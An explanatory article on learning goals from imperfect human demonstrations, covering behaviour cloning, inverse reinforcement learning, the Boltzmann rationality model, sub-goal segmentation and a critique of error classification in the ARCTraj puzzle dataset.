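# Learning from imperfect human demonstrations: inferring a goal from errors, detours and varied strategies

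## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of someone doing the task. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to describe. For example, most people could steer a robot arm through clearing a table, but it is much harder to write down every movement, or a scoring rule that rewards only a cleared table. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that imitation may work poorly when the expert's behaviour is suboptimal or inconsistent. Ordinary people's behaviour is often both. They fumble, take detours and do the same job differently from one day to the next, and the recording includes all of this without marking which parts they intended.

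### A walk to a café

A person walks from home to a café six blocks due east on the same street. The direct route takes six steps of one block each. The person instead walks one block north, six blocks east along the edge of a park and one block south, which makes eight steps. No side street connects the two routes along the way.

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing a task, used to teach a machine. Here, it is a recording of this walk. A *state* is a description of the situation complete enough that, together with whatever anyone does next, it determines what follows. Here, it is just the corner where the person stands. An *action* is what the person does in a state, here a one-block move in some compass direction. The *trajectory* is the demonstration's sequence of states and actions, here nine corners and the eight moves between them.

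A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states the person never visited. The trajectory doesn't show what the person would do at the five corners in the middle of the direct street, because they never stood there. Inferring a policy therefore takes some guesswork, even from a flawless demonstration.

The *goal* is what the person is trying to bring about. One can write it as a target state (being at the café) or as a *reward function*, a numerical score for states or actions that represents what the person wants. If each step scores −1 and the trip ends at the café, the direct route totals −6 and the park route −8. *Suboptimality* is the gap between the value the person achieved and the best value achievable under the true goal, so the park route has a suboptimality of 2.

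Now suppose the person enjoys the park, and passing it is worth 3 points. The park route then totals −5 and no route scores higher, so the same walk now has zero suboptimality. Nobody can determine suboptimality from a recording without knowing the goal, and the learner doesn't know it. For the same reason, *detour* here means any stretch of a trajectory longer than the shortest available path to the same point, whatever its cause, and does not imply a mistake.

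### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

*Behaviour cloning* is the simpler of the two standard methods. It means training a policy to predict the demonstrated action in each state. In its usual probabilistic form, the learner searches for the policy π that makes the recorded actions as likely as possible:

maximise Σ log π(a | s), summed over all recorded pairs of state s and action a

A policy trained on the café walk goes north at the front door because the person did. The method does not assess whether going north was a good idea. Its known weakness is a separate problem, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as covariate shift. Small prediction errors carry the machine into states that the demonstrator rarely or never visited, where it has little data to guide it, so it errs again and drifts further. If the cloned walker were placed in the middle of the direct street, its next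 move would be unpredictable.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes the longer way round. The learner infers a reward function from the observed behaviour, and can then work out a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. In its strictest form it looks for a reward function R under which the demonstrated trajectory does at least as well as any alternative:

R(demonstrated trajectory) ≥ R(τ), for every available trajectory τ

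A reward can apply in more situations than a list of moves. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that must drive across a city quickly, with only an expert's routes as a guide. A cloned policy might contain a right turn at one particular junction, which is useless at junctions the expert never reached. A learner that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets the expert never drove.

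The strict form assumes that the walker makes no mistakes, so in the café example the learner cannot conclude that the person took a wrong turn. It has to infer either that something about the park route is worth two extra steps or that extra steps don't matter to the walker.

### Even perfect behaviour fits several rewards

Even if the person had taken the direct street and made no errors, a learner still couldn't pin down the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons. First, a reward that is the same for everything makes all behaviour optimal, including the person's. Second, rescaling a reward, say by doubling every number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Third, the behaviour may not distinguish between two rewards that both explain it.

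Only the last of these is likely to cause trouble in practice. Suppose passing a park is worth half a point to one person and a point and a half to another. Both take the direct street to this café, since the park route is two steps longer, and their recordings are identical. In a town where the park route is only one step longer, the first person should go direct and the second should go by the park. A learner that had guessed the wrong value would choose the wrong route there, and nothing in the recordings would have revealed the error.

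Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect this ambiguity to be irreducible because people can have different motives for doing the same thing. Practical algorithms use a tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the explanation that fits the data and assumes the least beyond them. The rule gives the learner a single answer but adds no evidence about the person.

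### Choices with errors in them

To allow for mistakes, a learner needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the *Boltzmann model*, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It assumes that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. For a single action a in state s:

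P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over every action a′ open to the person in s

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking a in s and carrying on from there. The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options whose values differ by one point, the person chooses the better one 50 per cent of the time at β = 0, about 73 per cent at β = 1 and over 99 per cent at β = 5. These figures depend on the units of the reward, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

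*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same formula to whole trajectories, treating a demonstration as one choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. As β goes to infinity, the formula gives back the strict inequality of the faultless walker. With a finite β, the learner can calculate how probable the recorded walk would be under each candidate reward, then use Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the rewards that make the walk likely. How strongly the café detour counts as evidence that the person likes the park then depends heavily on the β the learner assumes.

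What β measures in a person is not fully settled. Jeon and colleagues derive the model by assuming that a person settles for a choice that is good enough on average, with a lower β for lower standards. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports another derivation, in which β represents the energy a person can put into finding the best action. Neither derivation describes someone who improves with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the model captures a failure to optimise and must be extended to describe a demonstrator who is still learning.

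The bigger limitation is that the formula allows for only one kind of mistake, a random one that becomes rarer as it becomes more serious. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that human errors are more systematic. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats the smoking as a choice with some random error will predict very well whether the person smokes tomorrow, but may still be wrong about what they value.

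### Four readings of one detour

The simplest explanation for the eight-step route is that the person turned north without thinking. From that first corner, they had seven blocks left whether they continued past the park or turned back, so one wrong move at the front door explains the whole detour. A learner that accepts this explanation should take the direct street next time and ignore the park.

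Suppose instead that the person wrongly believed roadworks had closed the direct street. The learner should again go direct, but it can now also usefully tell the person that the street is open. Until someone does, the same eight steps will appear in each day's recording, and a learner that treats the repetition as a sign that the person likes the route will be mistaken. The person thinks only one route is available. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the set of options a demonstrator is choosing from, and that a learner may get it wrong.

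If the person likes the park, the eight-step route was the right one. The learner should repeat it and look for greenery when it plans a walk for the same person in another town.

The person may also take the park route out of habit, perhaps because they used to work beside the park. In that case, the learner can safely predict the same route for tomorrow, but it has no reason to seek out parks elsewhere. It should ask the person whether they want it to suggest the direct street on their usual trip.

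People also disagree about how to explain a walk like this. Evans and colleagues showed 40 people a small grid of streets on which a figure takes a longer way to a vegetarian café, and asked them to explain his route. The participants suggested false beliefs (he was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it had closed) and plain preferences more often than a subtler explanation, that he went the long way to avoid a tempting doughnut shop, which involves neither a mistake nor a preference for anything on the longer route.

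The disagreement extends to researchers with far more data. Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, analysed 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco and found them consistently longer than the shortest path. They attributed this to a planning shortcut in which walkers favour streets that point towards the destination. When start and finish were 150 metres apart, a model built on that idea fitted 68 per cent of walks better than a model of noisy distance-minimising did, but at a kilometre the figure was only 53 per cent. Carlo Ratti co-authored both that paper and *Desirable streets* (Salazar Miranda, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which used deviations in the paths of Boston pedestrians to build an index of how desirable each street is.

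A detour reflects a limit of planning in one study and the walker's preferences in the other. Both explanations can be partly right, and Bongiorno and colleagues name trees, attractions and routine among the influences they did not test. But a learner serving one particular walker would need to know which explanation applied, and it couldn't determine that from a GPS trace alone.

### Three things to ask of a learner

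How much any of this matters depends on what the learner is for.

The learner may only have to act as the person did. This is true of a driverless car that must predict where a pedestrian will go next. For the car, the park route is correct under all four readings, and removing the detour from the data would make its predictions worse. Skalse and Abate note that when the purpose is imitation, an inferred reward needn't match the person's real intentions as long as it helps the learner imitate them.

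A piece of algebra in the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues shows why. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, such as blocks walked and blocks spent beside the park, with a weight vector w of length at most 1. Write μ for the feature totals that the machine's policy produces on average and μ* for the person's. If the two differ by at most ε, then

|w·μ − w·μ*| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ*‖ ≤ ε

and the machine earns within ε of what the person earned, whichever weights happen to be the true ones. A machine that walks eight blocks, six of them beside the park, therefore does exactly as well as the person by the person's own standard, and no one has had to find out whether the park mattered. It also does no better. If the detour was a slip, the machine wastes the same two blocks.

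Doing what a person *meant* to do differs from copying what they did, because the learner has to decide which moves to leave out. Developmental psychologists make a similar distinction. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* contrasts broad definitions of imitation, which include copying any observed behaviour, with narrow ones, which require the child to reproduce an action as a means to a particular goal.

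The best-known experiment on the narrow kind is by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, and is described in *What's Special about Human Imitation?* Infants of 14 months watched an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. They used their foreheads too when her hands had been free on the table, but used their hands when she had wrapped herself in a cloth that covered hers. The usual interpretation is that infants copy an odd action if the adult chose it freely, because she must have had a reason, but not if her circumstances obviously explain it. In *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors*, however, infants of the same age watched an adult hit a cup with her elbow although her hands were free, and they hit it with their hands.

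A machine needs some way to sort the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard, and more accurate prediction won't provide one. Christiano, in an essay on inferring goals from behaviour, argues that a perfect model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". A model of the teacher's mistakes could make the machine better than its teacher, because it identifies what to discard. On the café walk, the machine would discard the detour if it was a slip or came from a false belief, and keep it if the person likes the park. A detour made out of habit is harder to classify. The person meant to turn north, in the sense that nothing went wrong, but might still be glad of the shorter way. Someone has to decide which sense of "meant" the machine should follow.

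The third job is to state the person's goal, without having to walk anywhere. If the person likes the park, the goal includes the park, but under the other three readings it is just to get to the café. A machine that mistakes a slip for a liking for parks will lengthen this person's walks wherever there is a park to pass, whereas one that copies the slip wastes two blocks on a single route.

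## Cutting a trajectory into sub-goals

The walk to the café took eight steps where six would have done, so it contains a detour if the person was heading for the café from the moment they left home. But if they first had a letter to post at the corner one block north of the café, the same walk contains no detour. They reached that corner in seven steps, the fewest possible from home, and one more step took them to the café.

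A *sub-goal* is an intermediate state that a person aims for on the way to the goal, here the corner with the letterbox. A learner has to decide on the sub-goals before it can look for detours, because it can't judge whether a stretch of walking is too long without knowing where the person was heading. Researchers call this step segmentation, and it can produce too many pieces or too few. A learner that cuts the walk at every corner gets eight one-block pieces, none of which could be shorter, so it will never find a detour. If it makes no cuts, it will mistake the trip to the letterbox for an error.

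### Counting the states that people share

In *Addressing and Visualizing Misalignments in Human Task-Solving Trajectories*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2024) look for sub-goals where many people's trajectories meet. Their data come from people solving puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. People did this on a website that had tools for selecting, painting, moving and copying parts of the grid, and that logged every action. A state is essentially the grid at one moment.

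People working on the same puzzle often produce the same half-finished grids. Kim, Lee and Kim treat these grids as the waypoints people were aiming for. They call a state *popular* if enough trajectories visit it:

s is popular if N(s) ≥ θ(n)

Here n is the number of trajectories for the puzzle, N(s) is the number of those that pass through s, and θ is a threshold that depends on n.

In an invented puzzle, the solver has to cut the smallest rectangle out of a crowded grid. There are 25 trajectories, and the threshold is five visits.

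| State | Trajectories that visit it | Popular? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting grid | 25 | yes |
| Smallest rectangle moved to the top-left corner | 13 | yes |
| Grid trimmed to the wrong rectangle | 6 | yes |
| Every other rectangle painted black | 4 | no |
| Grid trimmed to the smallest rectangle (the answer) | 21 | yes |

The program then goes through each trajectory in order. When it reaches a popular state, it tags every action since the previous popular state with that pair of states. This tag is the *intention label*. One solver moves the rectangle to the corner one cell at a time, in 16 moves, and then trims the grid. The 16 moves get the label (start, corner), and the trimming gets (corner, answer). Another solver copies and pastes the rectangle into the corner in two actions, which also get (start, corner). Because the labels match, the program can identify the two sequences as ways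 of doing the same thing and compare their lengths.

Other solvers get less useful labels. Someone who paints the other rectangles black and then trims the grid gets (start, answer) for the whole attempt, because too few people share the step in the middle. Someone who trims the grid to the wrong rectangle, resets it and starts again gets (start, wrong rectangle) for the first attempt. This label is correct in the sense that she was trying to produce that grid, but it doesn't show a learner that the grid isn't a step towards the answer. If a solver goes off course and gives up at an unusual grid, the last stretch gets no label, because no popular state follows it.

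The method needs no reward function, no assumption about how people make errors and no annotation of the recordings. It does need many people to do the same task and reach exactly the same states, which depends on how the software records them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCTraj*, the paper that describes the dataset, that 43.7 per cent of its grids recur across trajectories. Only 11.4 per cent do in H-ARC, an older dataset that covers the same 400 puzzles but mostly logs edits to single pixels. With a robot arm, where the state is a list of joint angles, two people would almost never produce the same state, so the angles would have to be rounded before any state could be popular.

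### How many visits are enough

Kim, Lee and Kim set the threshold at √n, which gives the five visits for 25 trajectories. The formula in the body of their paper can be read as 1/√n, most likely because a footnote mark follows the root sign, but the footnote itself uses √n. As a threshold on the number of visits, 1/√n would be a fifth of a visit for 25 trajectories, so every state that anyone reached would be popular. It works only as a threshold on the share of trajectories, where it is equivalent to √n because a fifth of 25 is five.

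The square root is a convention from fields such as text search, where engineers use it to separate frequent items from rare ones. Kim, Lee and Kim also tried log n and 0.2n to see whether the choice matters. They found 11.4 popular states with log n, 6.5 with √n and 7.1 with 0.2n, and concluded that the method is robust.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim, Choi and colleagues put the average at 25.5 trajectories per puzzle, and that is almost exactly where √n and 0.2n cross:

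| Trajectories (n) | log n (natural) | √n | 0.2n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 3.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 20 |

Two of the three rules are therefore nearly identical on a typical puzzle, so they should give similar results. The third, log n, differs there and yielded 75 per cent more popular states than √n. Two rules could also yield similar totals but select different states. A more informative test would compare, say, 0.1n with 0.4n and count how many actions change their label.

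Some labels would certainly change, and so would conclusions about people. In an example from Kim, Lee and Kim, the website has no cropping tool, so solvers have to get a rectangle out of a grid by a longer route, and one of them takes 16 moves. If only the starting grid and the answer are popular, no single action connects them, and the long route is attributed to the missing tool. If the half-finished grids are popular too, the 16 moves fall between two states that a couple of actions could have connected, and the long route is attributed to the solver's not knowing the tools. Their counts of each type of error therefore depend on where the trajectories are cut.

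Any threshold on visits also loses strategies that few people use. Under the square-root rule, a state that a fraction p of trajectories visit becomes popular once pn ≥ √n, or n ≥ 1/p². A step that one solver in ten takes is not popular at 25 trajectories but becomes so at 100. It never becomes popular under the 0.2n threshold, however many trajectories there are. With the square-root rule, a wrong grid that one solver in ten produces also becomes a sub-goal at 100 trajectories. Kim, Lee and Kim assume that people solve a given puzzle in similar ways. They acknowledge that this may oversimplify, and that some of the stretches their method marks as faulty may be creative alternatives.

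The threshold counts trajectories, not people, so common mistakes can pass it more easily than it suggests. On average, each puzzle has 25.5 trajectories from 13.9 participants, and three people who each make the same mistake on two attempts can make a wrong grid popular. Counting each person once would fix this. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) credits McGovern and Barto with a stricter rule, which looks for states that *successful* policies visit often. Applied to people, this rule would remove mistakes that end in a wrong answer but keep those that people correct on the way to the right answer.

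In the dataset paper, Kim, Choi and colleagues instead define a shared intention as a selected region together with a type of operation, when that combination recurs across people solving the same puzzle. Two people who select the same red square and recolour it blue share an intention even if their grids never match and they therefore have no popular state in common. Two people who arrive at the same grid, one by moving a shape and the other by copying it, share a popular state but perform different operations. The region-and-operation definition works better when people do the same steps in a different order, but it is less useful for finding detours because it gives no end point from which to measure them.

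### Inferring a sub-goal for each action

Finding sub-goals by looking for states that many demonstrations pass through requires many demonstrations. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the sub-goal that would make each recorded action sensible. "Nonparametric" here means that nobody has to fix the number of sub-goals in advance.

Each sub-goal g has the simplest possible reward function: a positive number at the state g and zero everywhere else. The person picks actions by the Boltzmann model with respect to whichever sub-goal they are pursuing. The learner assigns every state–action pair to a sub-goal, using a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who tend to sit at tables that are already busy. For an action a in state s, the options have these weights:

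existing sub-goal j: n_j × P(a | s, g_j)

new sub-goal: η × P(a | s, g_new)

Here n_j is the number of other pairs already assigned to sub-goal j, and the researcher sets η to control how readily new sub-goals appear. Suppose η is 1 and nine other pairs are already assigned, six to one sub-goal and three to another. Before the learner considers the tenth pair's action, that pair has a 60 per cent chance of joining the larger group, a 30 per cent chance of joining the smaller one and a 10 per cent chance of starting its own. The Boltzmann term then shifts these odds towards sub-goals that make the action likely. The learner starts with a guess and repeatedly redraws each sub-goal and each assignment while holding the rest fixed, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. Over many rounds, better explanations come up more often.

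On the café walk, a single goal at the café explains every move except the first, the turn north. A second sub-goal at the letterbox corner would explain that turn too. Whether the learner adds it depends largely on two settings. A high β makes a wrong turn at the front door very improbable, which favours adding the sub-goal. A low η makes extra sub-goals improbable, which favours treating the turn as a slip. The researcher chooses these settings before the learner is given any data, and so partly determines which explanation it infers.

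Michini and How tested the method on a simulated grid of 400 squares. A walker visited three sub-goals in turn, and after 100 rounds the learner had found all three. It had still not settled on a sub-goal for some of the actions in between, because they were reasonable moves towards more than one. In a harder test, the walker visited four places and finished where it had started. The new method found all four places, but three standard methods that look for a single reward function failed, because no simple reward explains both leaving a square and coming back to it.

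The walker always chose the best action for its current sub-goal, though, so these tests do not show how the method handles a demonstrator's errors. The method also requires a model of how every action changes the state, and a solution to a planning problem for each distinct state in the recordings. To keep the planning manageable, Michini and How allow only visited states as sub-goals. This assumes that people eventually reach everything they aim for. The assumption fails when, for example, someone sets out for a shop but turns back halfway on hearing that it has closed.

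The method also ignores the order of the actions, so it can assign different sub-goals to two consecutive steps even if nothing happened between them. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, object that the method does not learn how the sub-goals relate to each other, and so cannot extend the person's plan to new situations. Their version makes actions close together in time or space more likely to share a sub-goal, and it outperformed the original on all their test tasks.

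### Cutting where the movement changes

Recordings of physical movement offer another clue, because people often move differently once they start on a new part of a task. Parallel parking, an example from Krishnan and colleagues, has a phase of pulling up alongside the space and a phase of backing into it. They assume that within one phase, each state follows from the last by the same simple linear rule, plus some noise:

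x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + noise

In a switching linear dynamics model, a trajectory should be cut wherever the matrix A_i changes. The learner can find these cuts without estimating the matrices. It slides a short window along each recording, sorts the windows into groups of similar movement, and marks the state at each moment the group changes. It then pools the marked states from all the demonstrations and looks for clusters, each of which becomes a sub-goal. Because a cluster covers a region, people don't have to pass through exactly the same point.

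Pooling filters out one person's hesitation, because nobody else hesitated in the same place. But if most people fumble at the same spot, such as a stiff drawer, that spot would look like a stage of the task. A sub-goal that doesn't change the movement gets no cut. On the café walk, the movement changes at the two turns, so these would be the candidate cuts whether the person took the route by mistake, out of habit or for the sake of the park. If they wanted to pass a statue halfway along, the recording would not show this.

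A later method from the same group, sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning (SWIRL), needs only a record of the states, so it can in principle learn from video of a person without a log of their exact commands. It assumes that every demonstration succeeds and goes through the same stages in the same order, and it keeps a bunch only if it contains a change from every demonstration. With 25 trajectories, SWIRL therefore requires changes from all 25, while the square-root rule requires them from only five. If one skilled person found a way to skip a stage, SWIRL would discard that stage for everyone else too.

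In *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery*, Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury (2019) add that SWIRL relies on state features that already distinguish the stages. Šošić and colleagues criticise the group's approach for working in separate steps that each pass on only a single best guess, so an early wrong cut is never corrected. They also consider the sliding window an improvised way to account for time.

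Hidden Markov models deal with time more directly. They assume the person is in one of several unobserved modes at each moment, and estimate how likely each mode is to follow another. In some of the versions that Šošić and colleagues survey, a mode is a pattern of movement, which is fairly easy to fit but doesn't show what the person wanted. In others, each mode has its own reward function. That is closer to a sub-goal, but the most flexible version has to run inverse reinforcement learning several times for every round of sampling. Research on this continues with *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its method is also called SWIRL, for "switching IRL", but it is a different method, for studying animals whose motives change over time and whose decisions depend on what they did earlier.

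Paul and colleagues use a neural network to find the stages. The user chooses how many there should be, say four. The program cuts every trajectory into four equal lengths and trains the network to predict, from a state alone, which quarter it came from. The network tends to give similar states from different trajectories the same label, so its predictions move away from the equal cuts. The program then uses dynamic time warping, a way of stretching one sequence to fit another, to force the predictions into the order one to four. It retrains the network on the corrected labels and repeats the process until few labels change.

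In a game where a ball has to pass through the gaps in a set of rings, the program's four stages matched the four gaps. In two tasks with a simulated four-legged walker and no such bottlenecks, it cut the path into roughly equal parts. Those cuts can still serve as progress markers for training, and on the longer walk ten or more of them worked much better than five. But they aren't evidence of places the walker was trying to reach, because the program returns as many stages as the user asks for, whether or not the task has any. The demonstrations came from trained agents and an automatic controller, so we can learn little from the experiments about people who do the stages in different orders. Paul and colleagues do find that the method tolerates some departure from the assumed order, though larger departures have more effect on how fine the cuts are.

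### Asking a model that watches the video

Vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text together, have general knowledge of what tasks look like. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) uses such a model only to name subtasks. The method first cuts recordings from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, wherever the gripper grasps or releases an object. Moving a mug onto a plate and a pudding beside the plate gives four pieces. The model looks at eight frames from each piece and picks a name from a fixed list of subtasks. It does this several times, and the method keeps the most frequent answer. Gripper signals are easy to check, but a fumbled grasp can add cuts that the person never intended, and pushing a cup with a closed gripper produces no cuts.

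Finding the cuts from video alone is much harder. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 robot recordings with expert-reviewed cuts. A predicted segment counted as correct only if it had the right skill name and its overlap with the true segment was at least 70 per cent of the total time the two covered. Scores ran to 100, with penalties for both missed and invented segments. The best general model tested, GPT-5.6-sol, scored 21.4, and a model the team trained for the task scored 33.8. GPT-5.6-sol scored 63.4 on the sequence of skills alone, without timing, so it often identified the actions and their order but misplaced the boundaries between them.

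On short recordings, with up to four actions, the four general models that Wei and colleagues analysed produced about one and a half times too many segments. On recordings with nine or more actions, they found only 51 to 65 per cent of the true number, partly because they merged successive actions. A learner using these cuts would tend to see too many detours in short tasks and overlook them in long ones.

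People can correct the cuts, but this is expensive. *LA4VLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model only to propose segments, which people then check and refine. Wei and colleagues estimate that careful human annotation costs about 100 dollars per hour of video. To avoid most of that cost, they have people annotate a few recordings of a task, then use a program to transfer the cuts to the rest by matching movement and gripper signals. With one annotated recording per task, this method scored 71.0, compared with 35.0 for GPT-5.6-sol. With four, it scored 79.3.

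Those scores come from tasks in which every recording contains the same skills in the same order. Outside the test, Wei and colleagues found a sweeping task in which some operators tipped the rubbish into a bin at the end and others stopped after sweeping. They excluded such tasks from the procedure. Where the annotated examples of a task disagreed, the share of recordings with every segment correct fell from 80.5 to 57.4 per cent. Some of the disagreement came from the annotators and some from real differences in how people did the task. A mistake in an annotated example also spread to the other recordings of that task. The most accurate of these methods therefore works best when people do a task in much the same way, although a learner needs it least in those cases.

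*VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cuts demonstrations for a different purpose, which is to make the robot faster. People who teach a robot by steering its arm tend to move slowly to avoid mistakes, and a robot that copies them is slow too. A vision-language model watches the whole video and marks which stretches to speed up and which to keep at the demonstrated pace. The training program then drops more of the frames from the stretches marked for speeding up. The labels show where the task needs care but not what the person was aiming for, since a robot carrying a stack of blocks to the wrong platform would need as much care as one carrying it to the right platform.

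VOLT marked the whole carry of that stack of blocks as needing care, while two methods that rely on movement data did not. SAIL reduces each trajectory to waypoints and treats the places where they cluster as needing precision. Carrying the stack is one smooth line with few waypoints, so SAIL sped it up and the stack fell apart. DemoSpeedup trains a preliminary policy and measures how varied its actions are at each moment, on the theory that people act alike where precision matters. Its labels switched back and forth between fast and slow during the carry, and the stack fell apart again. DemoSpeedup was also too cautious in general. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues suspect this is because the target stood in the same place in every demonstration, so people moved alike near it whether or not they needed to be precise. Popular states have the same weakness, since people can agree on something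 for reasons unrelated to what they want.

Across five tasks on a real robot arm, VOLT's policies finished about 2.13 times as fast as policies trained on the original recordings, with similar success rates. SAIL's policies were even faster but failed more often on two of the tasks. Part of VOLT's speedup doesn't depend on cutting the recordings well, because in three of the tasks even the stretches marked as needing care ran at double speed.

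The quality of the cuts did matter when the robot had to plug a connector into a socket. It succeeded 63 per cent of the time with VOLT's full instructions, which include general guidelines and worked examples from other tasks. When Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues removed the guidelines, the examples and the model's written reasoning, success dropped to 32 per cent, below the 53 per cent of a policy trained at the original speed. The model still got the order of events right, but it usually ended each subtask too early, so the robot sped up while still closing its gripper.

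## Sorting detours and errors by cause

Splitting a trajectory into segments shows a learner which ones are long, but not why. A person who takes 17 actions to crop a picture may be working around a missing tool, may not know about an available tool, or may be cropping the wrong thing. A learner with better tools should skip the workaround. It can replace a clumsy sequence with a shorter one that produces the same result, but if the person misunderstood the task, the result they were aiming for is also wrong.

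Kim, Lee and Kim tried to sort these causes automatically and count them across a large set of recordings.

### The puzzle recordings

Kim, Choi and colleagues use ARCTraj, a dataset of 10,672 attempts by people at 400 grid puzzles. They put the number of people at "more than 300" in their text but about 100 in a table. For every action, the log stores the operation, the part of the grid the person applied it to, the grid itself and the time. Each attempt also has a user number, so researchers can put one person's attempts in order.

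The log contains 208,721 actions, or about 20 per attempt. About 60 per cent of them select a region without changing the grid, which leaves about eight edits per attempt. Nearly two thirds of the edits follow a single selection, but one followed 386 consecutive selections. The person who made it may have been checking a pattern cell by cell or clicking idly, and it is impossible to tell which from the log.

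### A test for each cause

Kim, Lee and Kim compare each stretch with an ideal, which is one action that would have taken the person straight from its start to its end. The stretches run between popular states, the grids that many people's attempts share. Write s and s′ for the popular states at the two ends, and f(s, a) for the grid that results from taking action a in s. If the person got from s to s′ in one action, the stretch is aligned. Otherwise the algorithm looks for a cause:

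- *Missing function*: no action a on the website gives f(s, a) = s′.
- *Unfamiliarity*: some action a gives f(s, a) = s′, but the person took a longer way.
- *Misunderstanding*: the attempt ends on a grid that isn't the correct answer. Kim, Lee and Kim call this "cognitive dissonance", which normally means something else in psychology.

As printed, the algorithm compares the result of an action with the next state in the recording, so every action passes. The test makes sense only if "next state" means the next popular state.

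The cropping puzzle would take one action if the website had a crop tool. Without one, someone who knows the site well takes three actions, copying the smallest rectangle, pasting it into the top-left corner and resizing the grid. This detour illustrates a missing function. Someone who hasn't discovered copy and paste makes the 16 single-cell moves instead, then resizes. Kim, Lee and Kim use those moves as their example of unfamiliarity. In a third attempt, which they class as a misunderstanding, the person also moves cells one at a time but picks the wrong rectangle.

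The algorithm doesn't reliably reproduce this sorting. It looks for a single action that could replace the 16 moves, but copying and pasting are two actions. If copying doesn't count as an action because it leaves the grid unchanged, the algorithm attributes the moves to unfamiliarity, as intended. If copying does count, the algorithm attributes them to the website, even though the solver could have avoided them.

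"Missing function" is a leftover category. It includes any stretch that one action can't cover, whether the person needed three actions and took three or needed three and took thirty. Comparing each stretch with the shortest sequence the website allows would be fairer. Of the 17 actions, one accounts for the ideal crop, two more are needed because the tool is missing, and the solver added the other 14. Only those 14 make up a detour, because the person who copied, pasted and resized took the shortest path available.

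One cause can also add to the detour produced by another. In another puzzle, the solver has to extend the grid to ten rows and continue a magenta zigzag into the new space. The website's resize tool wipes the grid, so solvers had to redraw what was already there. Some of them coloured cells a few at a time, although the site lets people paint a whole selection at once. A solver who paints this way before resizing has to repeat the slow work after the resize tool erases it. Splitting those actions between not knowing the paint tool and losing work to the resize tool would be fairly arbitrary.

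### What the counts show

Kim, Lee and Kim call a stretch misaligned if any of the three causes applies. Their counts, with the relative length of each kind of stretch worked out from them, are as follows:

| Cause | Share of stretches | Share of actions | Average length (aligned = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned) | 91.11% | 49.57% | 1 |
| Missing function | 4.15% | 27.54% | 12.2 |
| Unfamiliarity | 2.31% | 11.30% | 9.0 |
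| Misunderstanding | 2.43% | 11.59% | 8.8 |

About 9 per cent of the stretches, those where something went wrong or got in the way, contain half of the actions. Plain behaviour cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, so half of its training examples would come from these stretches.

Misaligned actions make up 50.43 per cent of all actions, and more than half of them (27.54 per cent of all actions) are due to missing functions. Those actions are evidence about the website, not the person's goal. The grid at the end of the stretch still indicates what the person was trying to make, but the steps in between do not. A learner that treated those steps as free choices might infer that people enjoy colouring cells one at a time, which would be the same mistake as inferring a love of parks from someone who thinks the direct street is closed.

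The cropping puzzle suggests that some of the 27.54 per cent of actions attributed to the tools belong under unfamiliarity with the tools. Moving actions between these two causes doesn't change their total, which is 38.84 per cent of all actions, or 77 per cent of the misaligned ones, so the total is more reliable than the split.

The 91.11 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because the more common a detour is, the more easily the algorithm misses it. If enough people moved the rectangle one cell at a time along the same path, every grid on the way would become popular and each move would count as its own stretch. The algorithm would then record 16 aligned stretches instead of one detour.

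Only 35.24 per cent of trajectories are ideal from start to finish. This is compatible with 91.11 per cent of individual stretches being aligned, since an attempt with 11 stretches, each independently having that chance of being aligned, would be ideal about 36 per cent of the time. Kim, Lee and Kim describe the remaining 65 per cent or so as containing suboptimal behaviour, but some of those people did nothing suboptimal. The solver who copied, pasted and resized, for example, did as well as that website allowed.

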